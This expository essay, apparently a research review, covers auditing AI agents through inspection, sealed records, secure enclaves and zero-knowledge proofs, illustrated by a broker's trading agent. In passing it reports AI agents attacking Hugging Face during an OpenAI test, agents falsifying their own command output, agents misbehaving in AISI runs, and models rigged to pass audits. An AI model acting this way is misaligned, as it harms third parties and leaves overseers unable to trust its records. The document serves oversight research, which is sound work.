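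Researchers were arguing about access well before these incidents. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) objected to audits in which the auditor can only query a system and see its answers. They wanted auditors to be able to examine and modify the model's internals, and to see how the developer had trained and deployed it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because the answers come from the actual system under audit, and notes that such access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more.

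The answer may depend on how sure the auditor has to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
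| 2, moderate | Part of the system's internals, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Every model's internals, training data, any process or decision they choose | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs throughout and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

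Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought neither of the top two levels was feasible yet. Level three adds cryptographic records of training and gives auditors the authority to investigate anything that concerns them. Proofs therefore become more important in this scheme as inspection gets deeper, because auditors need both to rule out deception.

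They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still misjudge the company's overall risk. For example, a company may have a well-controlled public product and a riskier model in internal use. Proofs about the public product wouldn't reveal the internal model.

An inquiry at OpenAI this summer gives some idea of what happens when the company under investigation sets the terms. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together during a test to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in three outside researchers, who reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training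 and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what this search might have missed, OpenAI supplied a much larger set from a broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300, and the investigators substantially revised their report. If OpenAI had instead proved some fact about the first 285 transcripts, the proof would have been valid, but outsiders would have had little reason to ask for the rest.

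At least 96 transcripts in the larger set also showed clear evidence that agents had falsified the output of their own commands, so the records investigators rely on can be unreliable. The falsifications were small experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The Decoder reported that METR would like future investigators to have more access than it had, including running every model involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, and that it accepts a full inquiry might take weeks or months.

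### What European regulators can demand

AISI and METR both relied on agreements with the companies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives regulators powers over systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not the companies consent. These systems include ones that judge people's creditworthiness, so a lender's credit-scoring model would normally fall under the Act. Share trading isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so the broker's trading agent probably wouldn't.

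The logging duties were due to apply to systems on the list from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027. They agreed on a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. On that timetable, the lender doesn't yet have to keep these logs.

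Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. A log like Gopalakrishna's, which leaves out the order amounts, records events automatically but would probably still fall short by itself, because a line recording that a check passed helps to identify only the risk that the check covered. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act specifically requires logs to include the input data that led to a match, so a commitment to that data would not be enough.

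Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A hash chain could help show that a lender had not altered its logs, but a lender that published the hashes and deleted the logs before that period ended would still break the rule.

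Under Article 21, an authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons. Article 74 gives the national authorities that enforce the Act "full access" to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, where they need it for their work. A proof can't satisfy that duty, since the purpose of access is to let officials examine things for themselves. A provider might successfully argue that a proof makes access unnecessary when the question is narrow, such as whether the approved model produced a particular score, but not when an official doesn't yet know what is wrong.

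Proofs have a better chance of keeping source code private. Under Article 74, an authority can see the code only if it needs to do so to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved inadequate. A good proof could settle the question of compliance before then. If it doesn't, the officials who read the code are legally required to keep it confidential.

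### Leaks, cost, samples and reluctance

Gopalakrishna raises the most obvious objection, that somebody could steal a full log. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use for confidential business, such as having auditors work on the premises or on monitored devices, or letting only part of a team see the most sensitive material. AISI and Anthropic similarly limited who could read the unredacted transcripts. These measures protect the records from careless or dishonest auditors, but they do little to stop a thief who breaks into the log store.

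Deleting logs sooner would limit the damage from a theft, but it could also destroy evidence of incidents. Anthropic's first search for incidents, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group that also had internet access. The company found this group in August while collecting records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period in the AI Act, that evidence would have been gone by August.

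Expert investigators are also scarce and expensive. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting about verifying AI development, reports that outside evaluators often lack resources and can see little of how developers build their models. At OpenAI, three researchers used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days. Nobody is going to investigate a $42,000 share order on that scale, so proofs have a clear advantage for routine limits like those on share orders. The case for inspection is stronger when the harm is serious or nobody can explain what happened.

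Inspectors who read only a sample can easily miss the worst cases. If AISI had picked 12 of its 122 runs at random, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten that went wrong, and a nine-in-ten chance of missing the worst one. Instead, it reviewed every run, using both automated scans and experts. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and its model Claude then reviewed those. The search found no further incidents as serious. Using AI to read records reduces the need for sampling, but AI also misses things. METR had to hand much of its analysis to AI agents, and found their judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers.

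Inspection may also make people more secretive. METR's researchers admitted worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They said this worry had affected some of their wording, but they stood by their conclusions. A legal power to demand records would help, because a company couldn't avoid an awkward inquiry by not inviting one. It would help less with the broker's client, who may tell her agent less about her finances if she knows an official could one day read the conversation.

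## The case for sealed records opened under set conditions

Suppose the broker kept a sealed record of everything about the $42,000 order, including what the client told her agent and how the agent reasoned. On the day of the trade, the broker would commit to the record so that it couldn't be changed later, and prove that the order was under the limit. An outsider would read the record only if a random draw picked it, if something about the order looked suspicious, or if a court or regulator demanded it. The client could talk fairly freely to her agent, since a stranger would probably never read the conversation, but the record would still be available to an investigator if the trade went wrong.

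### Ballots, sniffer dogs and sealed court orders

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) named the general idea "structured transparency" in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has this property if it enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the total but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, because it can clear a bag without showing anyone what is in it.

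Ordinary disclosure is rarely so precise. Someone who receives a copy of a document can do whatever the law allows with it. Facts also come bundled together, so a doorman who checks your age on a driving licence sees your address too. A trusted overseer can look at everything on other people's behalf, but then somebody has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues thought that cryptography could help a lot with bundling and oversight. They accepted that it could never fully solve the copying problem, which limits any plan to open sealed records, because an auditor who has read a client's conversation can't be made to forget it.

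American courts often seal the orders that let police obtain a suspect's data from a technology company, because a suspect who found out could sabotage the investigation. The seals are meant to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, observed that courts forget many of them, so they become permanent in practice. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes that a judge who signs an order should immediately post a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date when the seal expires. On that date, anyone could ask for the order and check that the court has produced the document the judge signed. Publishing the date also lets people outside the court know when it has failed to unseal an order.

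### Sealing a million records

The broker first has to decide what goes into each record, and a proposal for public grant agencies offers a reasonable template. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes that the agency sign a bundle for each application. The bundle contains the AI model's output and hashes of the submitted file, the cleaned-up text the model read, the model itself, and its scoring rules. An appeal board could then confirm that the declared model had scored the unaltered application, although Bicakci stresses that this wouldn't show the score was fair. For the broker, the equivalents would be the client's instruction as she typed it, the text that reached the agent, the agent's version, and the order.

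The broker then has to commit to all its records in a way that lets it open one without opening the others. The usual method is a Merkle tree. The broker commits to each record, then hashes the commitments together in pairs. It pairs and hashes the results in the same way until only one hash is left, called the root. A million records take 20 rounds. The broker publishes the root, which is typically 32 bytes long, at the end of the day.

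To open a record, the broker gives the auditor the record, the random number from its commitment, and the 20 neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root. If her result matches the published root, the record is the one the broker sealed. The other 999,999 records stay hidden. A hash chain like Gopalakrishna's also exposes later changes, but to check an old entry the auditor has to recalculate every link between it and the latest published hash.

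If the broker can't produce a record it committed to, the regulator has to treat that as a violation, or embarrassing records will go missing. The tree can't reveal an order the broker never logged. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* concedes that no technology alone can make a log match what happened.

### What a random sample can find

The broker must publish the root before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could alter the chosen records before committing to them. The draw also has to use random numbers that the broker can neither predict nor influence.

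Calculating the selection from the root itself would need no outside source, but it would let the broker cheat. The broker could change the random number in a single commitment to get a completely different root, then check which records that root would select. It could repeat this until the selection missed everything it wanted to hide. If 50 of the million orders broke the rules and the auditor was going to open 10,000, the broker would need fewer than two attempts on average. If she was going to open 60,000, it would need about 22.

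If 50 of a million sealed records contain violations and an auditor opens 10,000 records at random, each violation has a 99% chance of staying sealed. The chance that all 50 stay sealed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, so she has about a 39.5% chance of finding at least one. If she opens 60,000, the chance of missing all of them is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so her chance of finding at least one rises to about 95.5%.

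| Violations among 1,000,000 orders | Chance of finding one in 10,000 records | Chance of finding one in 60,000 records | Records to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 950,000 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 26.6% | about 451,000 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 95.5% | about 58,000 |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | about 6,000 |

Sampling can therefore find a widespread fault with little work, but it is poorly suited to finding a rare one. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every violation she reads. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding at least one of the 50 falls from 95.5% to about 78% with the larger sample, and from 39.5% to about 22% with the smaller. Even if she misses none, she should expect to find only three of the 50 in 60,000 records. Reading that many at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work.

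At the speed Gopalakrishna measured, one processor core could prove in about three and a half hours that all million orders were under the limit. If the 50 violations were orders over $50,000, the proofs would reveal all of them. If they were instead purchases the clients had never asked for, all million proofs would still verify, and only someone reading the records might notice. This is the best argument for having the broker prove that every order meets the rules it can state, and having the auditor sample the records for everything else.

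She can improve her odds by opening suspicious records first. If the broker's warning systems flagged 20,000 orders, including 40 of the 50 violations, she would almost certainly find a violation by opening half of the flagged orders. But warning systems run checks that somebody wrote in advance, so she would still want a random sample to catch violations they missed. Proposals for verifying AI treaties also use sampling, and Project Mandala, a central-bank trial of automated compliance checks on cross-border payments, allows for spot checks by regulators.

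### Who holds the keys

If only the broker can open the records, it can refuse, or lose the key at a convenient moment. If only the regulator can, the client has to trust the regulator not to browse. Secret sharing avoids both problems by splitting a key among several holders. To see how it works, suppose the key is the number 7. The broker picks a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 4 with every step. After one, two and three steps, the line is at 11, 15 and 19, and the broker gives one of these numbers to each of three holders. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One holder alone has a single point, and lines through that point could start at any height. (Real systems use remainders on division by a very large prime, so a single share gives no hint of the key.)

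If the broker, the regulator and an independent custodian each held a share, the regulator and the custodian could together open a record over the broker's objections, but neither could do so alone. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a stricter version for compiling surveillance statistics. Each judge splits her figures into 12 shares, one for each federal circuit court of appeals, and all 12 are needed to recover them. The figures stay secret as long as at least one circuit's server is secure. Requiring every share works well for statistics but would be risky for evidence, because nobody could open a record if a single share were lost.

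Each record also needs its own key, because if one key opened the whole store, anyone who had used it for the $42,000 order could keep a copy and read the rest. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes a similar method for warrants, in which a cryptographic protocol narrows a large set of encrypted data to the records of the people a warrant covers and decrypts only those.

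The broker would probably keep a readable copy of recent orders for its own business. In that case, splitting the key wouldn't protect the client from the broker, but it would stop the broker from withholding the record.

When a single person holds a key, an American court may not be able to make him use it. The Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, and unlocking something can count as testimony, for instance that he knows the password. Courts make an exception when the admission is a "foregone conclusion". *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) argues that the government should have to show that it isn't relying on the person's truthfulness, and applies this test to opening commitments as well as to passwords. Companies don't have this protection, but regulators would still be safer settling the duty to open records in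 advance than litigating it after an incident.

### Running the auditor's tests in an enclave

An auditor may not need to read the records at all if she can run her own test on them. A secure enclave lets her do this without seeing the operator's data or showing the operator her test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed such a system for testing AI models:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test questions.
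2. An enclave starts up and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report linking the public key to the program in the enclave.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with her test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
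5. When a customer later uses the model through an enclave, it checks that the model's hash matches the log. The customer gets a signed statement linking the answer to the model and its test score.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court to show that the model driving the car was the one auditors had tested.

They tested the design on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, slightly fewer than the 2.04 from the same number of processor cores without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times the $2.61 cost without an enclave, mainly because an enclave needs a larger machine. An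 ordinary graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper gives a figure of 21.7, which matches the cost gap between the graphics chip and the processor without an enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full version.

Most of that overhead came from running a language model on a slow type of processor. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that using them could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. They added that running the test on several vendors' hardware would let each party choose which result to believe, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model.

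*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of graphics-chip enclaves involving staff at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The pilot used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Each side could see made-up samples of the other's data, and both had to approve the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and the rest was spent writing the test and agreeing to it.

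Google DeepMind took part in a test involving real secrets this year. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software. AVERI is a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported its launch in January.

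Secret questions are a good defence against the kind of cheating that Luck and colleagues demonstrated. But the Gemini pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so a sceptic could ask how much the result depended on trusting Google. The pilot also tested a model's answers to prepared questions, rather than an auditor's search through records of what an agent had done to real people.

*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* applies the method to records. An AI company encrypts its customers' conversations so that only an enclave can read them, and keeps no key. The company and the customer sign a plan that fixes which questions the company may ask. Inside the enclave, an open-source language model reads the conversations and releases only the agreed answer, which might be a single yes or no. If the model wrongly flags a customer, she can submit evidence to clear herself, and the enclave evaluates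 that too. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes such a protocol, in which both parties must sign again before anyone can widen the search.

With 16 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, starting with "Was the order above $25,000?", someone could work out the exact dollar amount of any order up to $50,000. The plan therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as their content. The records might also contain text designed to mislead the model that reads them. Because the model is public, a cheat could practise on a copy until the trick worked. *Auditor in a box* suggests choosing at random among several models, so that the cheat would have to fool all of them. The system is still a demonstration, and anyone can sign in as either party.

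### How long to keep the records, and how often to open them

Anthropic's late discovery of its January incident suggests that six months can be too short a time to keep sealed records. An SEC rule requires American brokers to keep records of customers' orders for at least three years, though it was not designed for records of an agent's reasoning.

Encryption doesn't exempt the records from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because somebody can still decrypt them. The regulation limits how much personal data firms can use and how long they can keep it. A customer can ask a firm to erase her data, though the firm may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Keeping every conversation indefinitely in case something goes wrong would be hard to justify, but keeping them for a fixed period required by statute would be much easier to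 justify. When the period ends, the holders can destroy the record and its key. The record's commitment stays in the tree, so the remaining records still match the root, but the commitment reveals nothing about the deleted record.

Officials who can open a store of records may also be tempted to open it often. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, affecting 57,392 accounts. Each request may have been reasonable, but the people affected often didn't know about it and so couldn't challenge it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a system that would at least let the public see how many orders judges were issuing. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes earlier proposals for unlocking phones in which officials who obtained part of a key would have to spend heavily on computing to recover the rest. This cost was meant to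 make mass surveillance unaffordable, but it would discourage a small regulator more than a rich intelligence agency. A public count and a limit on the number of openings therefore seem better suited to brokers.

The client has no say in most of these arrangements, so the broker and the regulator could both sign off on a wider search without her consent. In their paper on structured transparency, Trask and colleagues warn that a system can enforce its rules perfectly and still serve only the people who designed it, and they suggest asking "ideal for whom?" One remedy would be to notify the client whenever someone opens her record, with a delay if an investigation requires it.

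### Why neither side is satisfied

People who favour proofs object that thieves can steal a sealed archive and a future government can change the conditions for opening it. The broker avoids both risks if it never keeps the conversations. They can also argue that once the broker has committed to its records, it could answer many later questions with a proof, as ZkAudit does for a model's training data, without opening the records. This seems right for questions that somebody can write as a program, and regulators should ask for a proof first in those cases.

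People who favour inspection see the same weakness in set conditions as in predicates, since whoever writes the conditions has to foresee the signs of trouble. *Auditor in a box* partly accepts this. It would give an outside auditor access to a lab's data and part of its code so that she could decide which questions to turn into automatic checks. She would return periodically to look for new questions and to confirm that the old checks still covered the real system.

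In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the use of Tor could have been one of the conditions for opening the records. But if investigators had been allowed to open only the run that set off the alarm, they could have missed the other nine runs in which agents did things they shouldn't have. They needed to be able to widen the search to all 122 runs based on what they found. A rule that allows this gives investigators much of what they want from full access, but it also gives officials the power that people who favour proofs most fear they will overuse.

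## Whether the rule can be stated before the action

The dispute is about rules that nobody has managed to write as a calculation. Hardly anybody objects to a proof that an order was at most $50,000. But suppose the client bought the $42,000 of shares because the broker's own AI adviser recommended them. Rules on investment advice generally require the adviser to have reasonable grounds to think the recommendation suited the client. Whether it had those grounds depends on her savings and debts, when she will need the money, how well she understood the risk, and how these factors affect one another.

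The broker could prove something simpler, such as that no client put more than 20% of her savings into one company. This rule would have stopped the client's $42,000 purchase if she had $60,000 in savings. If she had $500,000, the broker could prove that the purchase followed the rule, even if she had told the adviser that she needed all the money for a house the following month. The broker can improve the list of rules in response to complaints, adding one about house purchases and later another about medical bills, but a proof covers only the rules on the list when the agent acts.

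### Turning a rule into arithmetic

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) sets out a method for turning written rules into a form a proof system can handle. Each condition becomes a calculation that equals zero if the condition is true and a positive number if it is false. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². "And" becomes addition, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if they are all zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero.

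Take a rule that the account must be open, and that either the client is an experienced investor or a supervisor has approved the order. Write *o*, *e* and *s* for the three facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The order complies if

(*o* − 1)² + (*e* − 1)² × (*s* − 1)² = 0

For an open account, an inexperienced client and an approved order, the total is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0. Without the approval, the total is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the order breaks the rule. The broker can prove that the total is zero while keeping its values for the three facts hidden.

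The formula doesn't settle whether this client counts as experienced, which is the hard part. In Gabbay's scheme, whoever writes the policy or operates the system fixes the predicate, and a program called a compiler turns it into arithmetic. The resulting certificate doesn't show that the policy was good or that the compiler had no bugs. Gabbay calls the difference between the formal rule and what the law or safety requires the "specification gap", and he thinks governance has to close it because mathematics can't. Gopalakrishna points out that Aegis, an earlier system for proving that agents complied with a policy, did not address who governs the predicates.

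*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated decision as a chain from a person's intention to a program and then to an output. Proofs and enclaves secure only the link between the program and the output.

### How well law translates into code

Translating law into code now works very well where the law is already numerical. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, turned 26 US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code. An AI model wrote a small function for each box on a form. The researchers ran the code on worked tax returns, and when a box came out wrong, the model rewrote the function for that box. When OpenAI's GPT-6 wrote the code, the final version got every box right on 51 new returns that accountants had prepared separately. When GPT-6 filled in the returns directly, it got 66% of them right, even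 with web search. With Claude Fable 5.1, the same repair procedure got only 72.5% of returns right.

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that tax is a good case because the inputs are mostly numbers, the reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and every figure can be traced to a document. Han and colleagues made the task easier still by working from forms, which the tax authority writes for ordinary taxpayers and which need less interpretation than statutes. They also had correct answers to test the code against.

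Without correct answers to compare against, a wrong translation can look right. When Wiles had GPT-4, a model from 2023, translate four legal statements into code, three of the results ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong rule. Two of those three imposed duties on the wrong people, though in one of them the model's comments described the rule correctly. In *Know Your Limits* (June 2026), five models turned legal reasoning problems into code for a logic solver, with error rates from 25.5% to 63.2%. Checking a translation's logic doesn't settle whether its meaning is right either. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a method for certifying translations from English into logic, accepted five translations that fit the sentence's grammar but not what speakers would ordinarily mean by it.

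Code translated from a law can rarely be tested against anything except the translator's own reading of that law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, found an exception in South Korea, where small and medium-sized firms get tax and other benefits and listed firms state in every annual report whether they qualify. Bae wrote the legal definition as code and compared its answers with 10,901 of these statements. The main rules alone agreed with 83 to 86% of them. A 2014 amendment had changed the size test, but a provision at the end of it let firms that qualified under the old test keep their status until March 2018. Adding that provision raised agreement to between 89 and 90%.

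Lawyers can read the provision as giving a firm that was still too large in April 2018 three more years of grace, or as ending its status at once. Bae's code used the second reading. In the 189 cases where the readings give different answers, the firms' statements matched Bae's reading in 130. A proof based on either reading would have been valid every time. Bae also cites earlier research in which legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on what the key terms meant.

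Some standards can't be written as code. German hospital regulation uses both a minimum number of operations and a judgement by health insurers about whether they have "justified substantial doubts" concerning a hospital. Bae could encode the minimum but not the judgement. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64%, so by the end a program that checked only the minimum would have been wrong about most of those sites. "Suitable advice" looks much more like the insurers' judgement than like the minimum number of operations.

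If the broker's translation of "suitable" turns out to be wrong, a signature on the predicate at least identifies who approved it. Gabbay's certificates also record the versions of the policy and the compiler, so an auditor can find out which translation applied at the time. Neither the signature nor the certificate determines who should pay. A court hearing the client's complaint would normally apply the legal standard itself and treat the broker's code as the broker's opinion of what it means. In South Korea, even a government ministry's official interpretations don't bind the courts.

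A regulator could write and publish the code for a rule. This would stop each firm from picking the reading that suits it best, but a mistake in the code would affect every firm at once. If firms write their own code, they should bear the loss when it misstates the rule. Otherwise they have a reason to prefer a lenient version.

### Proofs that consult an outside judgement

If no program can decide whether advice suited a client, perhaps a program could get the answer from someone who can. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks of this kind. In one of its examples, an AI system concludes from an employee's medical records that she is fit to work at heights, and a physician must judge the records to confirm this. In another, an AI system has designed a drug, and a prospective partner needs a laboratory test as evidence that the molecule has the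 claimed properties. Cryptographers call an outside source like the physician or the laboratory an oracle. The prover and the verifier can both query it, but neither can see how it reaches its answers.

In October, Chiesa and colleagues proved that no general method can check such conclusions while keeping the data secret. Researchers usually want checking to be quick, but the result holds even if the verifier can take as long as the original computation, or considerably longer. It also holds if the proof can leak some of the secret, as long as the verifier can't recover all of it or find other data that would pass the same check.

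The argument uses a table of random bits. A small version has three columns and eight rows, labelled 000 to 111, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1 chosen by coin toss. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Anyone could search a table this small. With 100 columns there are 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, so searching is hopeless, but someone who knows the label can check the row with 100 look-ups. In the drug example, the label is the molecule's structure, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means that the molecule passed.

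The argument then compares two tables:

1. Start with a table that has no row of zeros, so that the claim is false. About 37% of large random tables are like this.
2. A cheat picks a row at random and runs the honest prover's program. Whenever the program looks up that row, she tells it that the cell holds a zero.
3. Now imagine a second table, identical except that this row really does contain only zeros. Here the claim is true, and an honest prover would send exactly the same messages as the cheat.
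4. The verifier has to reject the claim for the first table and accept it for the second. He gets the same messages both times and the tables differ in only one row, so he has to look at that row.
5. To look up a row he has to name it, and its name is the secret.

A cheat can fool any verifier who never looks at the row. A verifier who does look at it can find the secret by testing each row he looked up. Chiesa and colleagues also showed that, for large tables, three probabilities must add up to at least 0.36: that the verifier rejects a true claim, that a cheat fools him, and that he recovers the secret. At least one of them is therefore 0.12 or more, but a secure system needs all three to be negligible.

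The result extends to debate, which some researchers hope to use for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. One AI defends a claim, another attacks it, and a judge decides. The second AI can save the judge a lot of work, but it doesn't help to keep a secret. If both AIs know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the defender knows it, the opponent and the judge act as a single verifier, so the argument about the table applies to them, and together they can recover the secret even if both follow the rules.

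### What a signed answer changes

The verifier in the table argument has to look up the row because he has no other way of knowing that the answers are genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove the difficulty by having the oracle sign every answer together with the question. In the medical example, it would work like this:

1. The program that checks the AI's conclusion puts questions about the employee's records to the physician. She signs each question together with her answer.
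2. The AI system keeps the records, questions, answers and signatures to itself.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it holds a set of records and signed answers that lead the checking program to accept the conclusion, and that every signature is valid.
4. The employer checks the proof with the physician's public key. He learns that her answers support the conclusion, but sees neither the answers nor the records.

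The third step is an ordinary computation, because checking a signature doesn't require asking the physician anything. To prove a false conclusion, the AI system would have to forge her signature. The employer's check is quick, and the method works for every computation that consults an oracle, provided that secure hash functions exist.

The physician still sees the questions, which may contain much of the medical record. The employer has to trust her to sign only genuine answers, and the employee has to trust her to keep the questions private. The records are therefore protected from the employer because somebody else reads them, which makes this method more like inspection than its cryptography might suggest. The checking program also chooses the questions. If it never asks about the employee's epilepsy, the physician may have no reason to mention it.

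The broker could use the same method for advice. A qualified reviewer would read the client's conversation with the adviser and sign a verdict of "suitable" or "unsuitable", and the regulator could check the result without seeing the client's finances. For a single recommendation, the proof does little more than a signed letter from the reviewer. It is more useful for combining many verdicts, for example to show that reviewers rejected fewer than 1% of a million recommendations without identifying any client. But one full-time reviewer would need about 42 years to read a million conversations at five minutes each, and the proof does not protect against a broker that hires lenient reviewers.

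A broker might therefore want to use an AI model as the reviewer. Chiesa and colleagues allow for this, since trusted hardware can run a model and sign its output. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a working design of this kind, which uses a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent receives and produces. The guardrail is publicly known and runs in an enclave around a private agent, and every response comes with a signed report that the guardrail was running. The client could confirm that the guardrail had screened her advice, but not whether it can distinguish good advice from bad.

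The impossibility theorem rules out only a method that works for every computation that consults an oracle, so particular computations may still have private proofs. The random table is as unhelpful as a source can be, because no cell gives any hint about another. A physician's answers about similar patients tend to resemble each other, and that regularity might make a cleverer method possible. The theorem does not affect computations that consult no outside source, so the order limit, the lender's credit scores and ZkAudit's questions about training data remain provable.

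*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every action that complies with a policy once the actions become complex enough. It favours a separate certificate for each action, which a broker already provides by proving that each order is under the limit.

### Passing an audit without deserving to

A rule such as "the model is at least 95% accurate" can be exact and still miss its purpose. Luck and colleagues rigged a model to pass this kind of audit, and it did badly on new cases. They also examined nine published schemes for certifying models without revealing them, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these were vulnerable as described, and the other three would be if the auditor tested with public data, an option their designers had suggested.

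The same thing happened with fairness. Some models gave men and women favourable decisions at almost the same rate during the audit but at very different rates afterwards. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data often revealed no problem.

Luck and colleagues propose a remedy in which the company commits to its model before the auditor draws test cases at random from the kind of cases the model will face in use. The company then proves how the committed model scores on them. This order keeps the company from tailoring the model to the test cases, and the commitment keeps it from swapping the model after seeing them.

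The auditor also needs enough cases. If she tests *n* of them, the chance that the error rate she measures is wrong by more than a margin *δ* is at most 2*e*^(−2*nδ*²). With 40,000 cases and a margin of one percentage point, this is about 0.07%. If she wants an error rate of no more than 5%, she sets the pass mark one margin higher, at 6%, so that a good model doesn't fail by bad luck. A model whose true error rate is above 7% will then almost certainly fail. The table shows how these figures change with the number of cases, for the same chance of a wrong result.

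| Test cases | Margin | Pass mark | True error rates the audit rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 7% | above 9% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 6% | above 7% |
| 160,000 | 0.5 points | 5.5% | above 6% |

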